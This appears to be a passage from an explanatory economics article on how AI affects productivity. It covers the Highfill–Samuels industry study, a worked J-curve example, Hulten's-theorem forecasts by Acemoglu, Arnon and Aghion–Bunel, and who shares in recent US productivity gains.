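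Highfill and Samuels made that kind of comparison in their study of growth, the companion to their work on industry prices. They applied the same difference-in-differences method to 38 measures of industries' output, inputs and workforces, using data up to 2023. In their main analysis, industries that used AI heavily had faster productivity growth and saved on inputs, and their workforces shifted towards younger and less educated people.

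The results were weaker when Highfill and Samuels changed the date when AI could have started to have an effect, but they still found that AI saved labour. With 38 measures, about two would appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The shift towards younger workers is hard to reconcile with Brynjolfsson's finding that AI has hurt the job prospects of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it.

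Measuring AI use was difficult too. In the 2022 data, 24.6% of companies didn't know whether they used AI, compared with 6.7% in 2018. The surveys also changed their questions and definitions from year to year. They don't cover government, so the study has no results for public services.

Highfill and Samuels compare the present uncertainty about AI with the debate over computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to agree that computers had made a large contribution to growth, and they came to agree partly because the statistics improved. Until 1999, for example, the national accounts did not treat software purchases as investment.

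### The J-curve in the statistics

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the J-curve to explain such delays. A firm that adopts a major new technology must also train its staff, reorganise their work and develop new products. This effort creates lasting value, as building a machine does, but national accounts usually omit it from output.

Suppose a firm works 100 hours a year and produces one unit of output an hour. In each of the first two years, it spends 10 of those hours learning to use AI. Each year's learning is worth 10 units and raises annual output by 3 units from the following year.

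| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours serving customers | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Hours learning to use AI | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 93 | 106 |
| Output including the unmeasured investment | 100 | 100 | 103 | 106 |

In the first year, measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm produces as much as before if its investment is counted as output. In the third year, measured productivity rises by 14%, while the true increase is 3%. The statistics understate productivity growth when the firm begins to invest and overstate it when the firm stops.

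The distortion also affects measured total factor productivity. By the third year, the firm produces 6% more from the same 100 hours. The extra 6 units are the return on its earlier investment, but they appear as an efficiency gain because the accounts don't include that investment as an input. If they did, they would show no gain in total factor productivity.

The dip in this example exists only in the statistics, unlike the mostly real losses that McElheran and colleagues found in factories. Both can happen at once, as when a firm builds useful skills while its production line runs badly.

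Brynjolfsson believes that America moved from the investment phase to the "harvest phase" in 2025. In the example, the harvest begins when the firm stops investing. Many companies were still increasing their AI investment in 2025, which suggests that the official figures may understate their productivity. However, the visible spending on chips and buildings may not rise and fall with the hidden spending on training and reorganisation.

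The theory is hard to test with productivity figures alone because it is consistent with both weak growth, while firms are still investing, and strong growth, once the investment begins to raise output. A better test would be to measure the hidden investment directly, for example by recording the hours staff spend on training and redesigning their work.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

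Forecasters often estimate AI's effect with a result known as Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. For small changes, it gives a simple rule:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and AI reduces its cost by 10%, the economy gains 0.2%. The people and equipment no longer needed for bookkeeping can produce something else of that value.

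In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this rule to estimate that AI would raise America's total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. He judged that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of the economy and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the economy. He put the saving in labour costs at about 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

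The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same approach. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* projects a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The yearly contribution rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in 2032.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also used Acemoglu's framework but read the evidence more optimistically than he did. Their median estimate was about 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year, or roughly 7% over a decade.

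The table shows how the same rule can give such different results. The second column uses Arnon's assumptions about current tools, before any improvement. The third is a hypothetical example that gives a result close to Aghion and Bunel's. For simplicity, labour's share of the cost is 53% throughout.

| | Acemoglu | Arnon, current tools | Optimistic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI could affect | 20% | 40% | 40% |
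| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 23% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 25% | 40% |
| Long-run gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% | 1.2% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's and Arnon's estimates differ mainly because they use different figures for the share of the economy affected. Both used a classification that sorts tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. In the middle group, AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. The researchers who created the classification gave this group a score of 0.5 for convenience.

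Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of each task. He counted only tasks where AI could do more than half, so he left this group out. Arnon used the original range and counted these tasks at 70%. The twofold difference therefore comes largely from how the two economists read the scale, rather than from different views of what AI can do.

In the optimistic example, most of the increase comes from the larger share of tasks worth automating. Raising that share from 23% to 80% multiplies the gain by about 3.5, while raising the labour saving from 25% to 40% multiplies it by 1.6.

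### Assumptions that have aged

The 23% figure is the most doubtful. It comes from a 2024 study of image-recognition systems, which firms often had to build for a single purpose at high cost. A general AI model can do many different tasks, and the price of a given level of capability has kept falling. Firms should therefore find it profitable to automate a larger share of tasks than in 2024.

The estimates of cost savings are also out of date. The studies Arnon used tested tools such as early versions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, usually as assistants for one type of task. Brynjolfsson has since found a small group of users whose AI agents carry out whole sequences of work, finishing in hours what used to take weeks. Arnon allows the labour saving to rise to 40%, but only over several decades.

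Even with better AI, the larger gains depend on people using it more often than many of the Danish chatbot users did. Kalyani, one of the St. Louis Fed economists, says new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread. Using AI for more of a job also requires firms to remove the bottlenecks around it.

Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate when changes are large. If AI made a task almost free, that task would account for very little of the economy's costs, and further improvements to it would add almost nothing. But the forecasts leave out new products and faster scientific research, which could make the gain much larger. Arnon also leaves out changes in quality, which could raise or lower the benefit.

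AI's effects will be uneven across services. Arnon estimates that generative AI could automate 76% of tasks in office support, but only 30% in teaching, 16% in health care support and 3% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. As the Baumol effect predicts, productivity gains in offices could raise the wages a care home has to pay, even if its own productivity improves little.

### Why users may not share in a national gain

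The headline productivity figure leaves out many of the services people depend on. It covers businesses that produce about 76% of GDP and excludes government and non-profit institutions. A public school that taught better or a charity hospital that treated more patients would not affect it directly.

The figure also doesn't show who receives a gain. The table gives changes for business outside farming over the year to the second quarter of 2026. It uses the numbers BLS published in September, before the upward revision to productivity.

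| | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | +2.2% |
| Hourly pay | +3.7% |
| Hourly pay after consumer inflation | −0.1% |
| Labour cost per unit of output | +1.4% |
| Other payments per unit, including profits | +9.2% |
| Price of business output | +5.0% |

Productivity rose, but prices rose faster, and workers' pay did not keep up with consumer prices. Labour costs account for only about 0.7 percentage points of the 5% rise in the price of output. The rest went to profits, interest, taxes and the cost of replacing equipment. Cervi asked who is really benefiting from the strong productivity growth.

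Workers did somewhat better in the third quarter, when hourly pay after inflation was 1.0% higher than a year earlier. But their share of business output was 53.0%, which the Times of Oman reports is the lowest since records began in 1947.

None of this shows that AI raised prices or profits. Prices might have risen even faster without AI, in which case service users benefited even though prices didn't fall. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar services that did and did not use AI.

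Higher measured productivity may not mean better service. For example, AI scribes encourage higher billing, which can count as extra output even when patients receive the same care.
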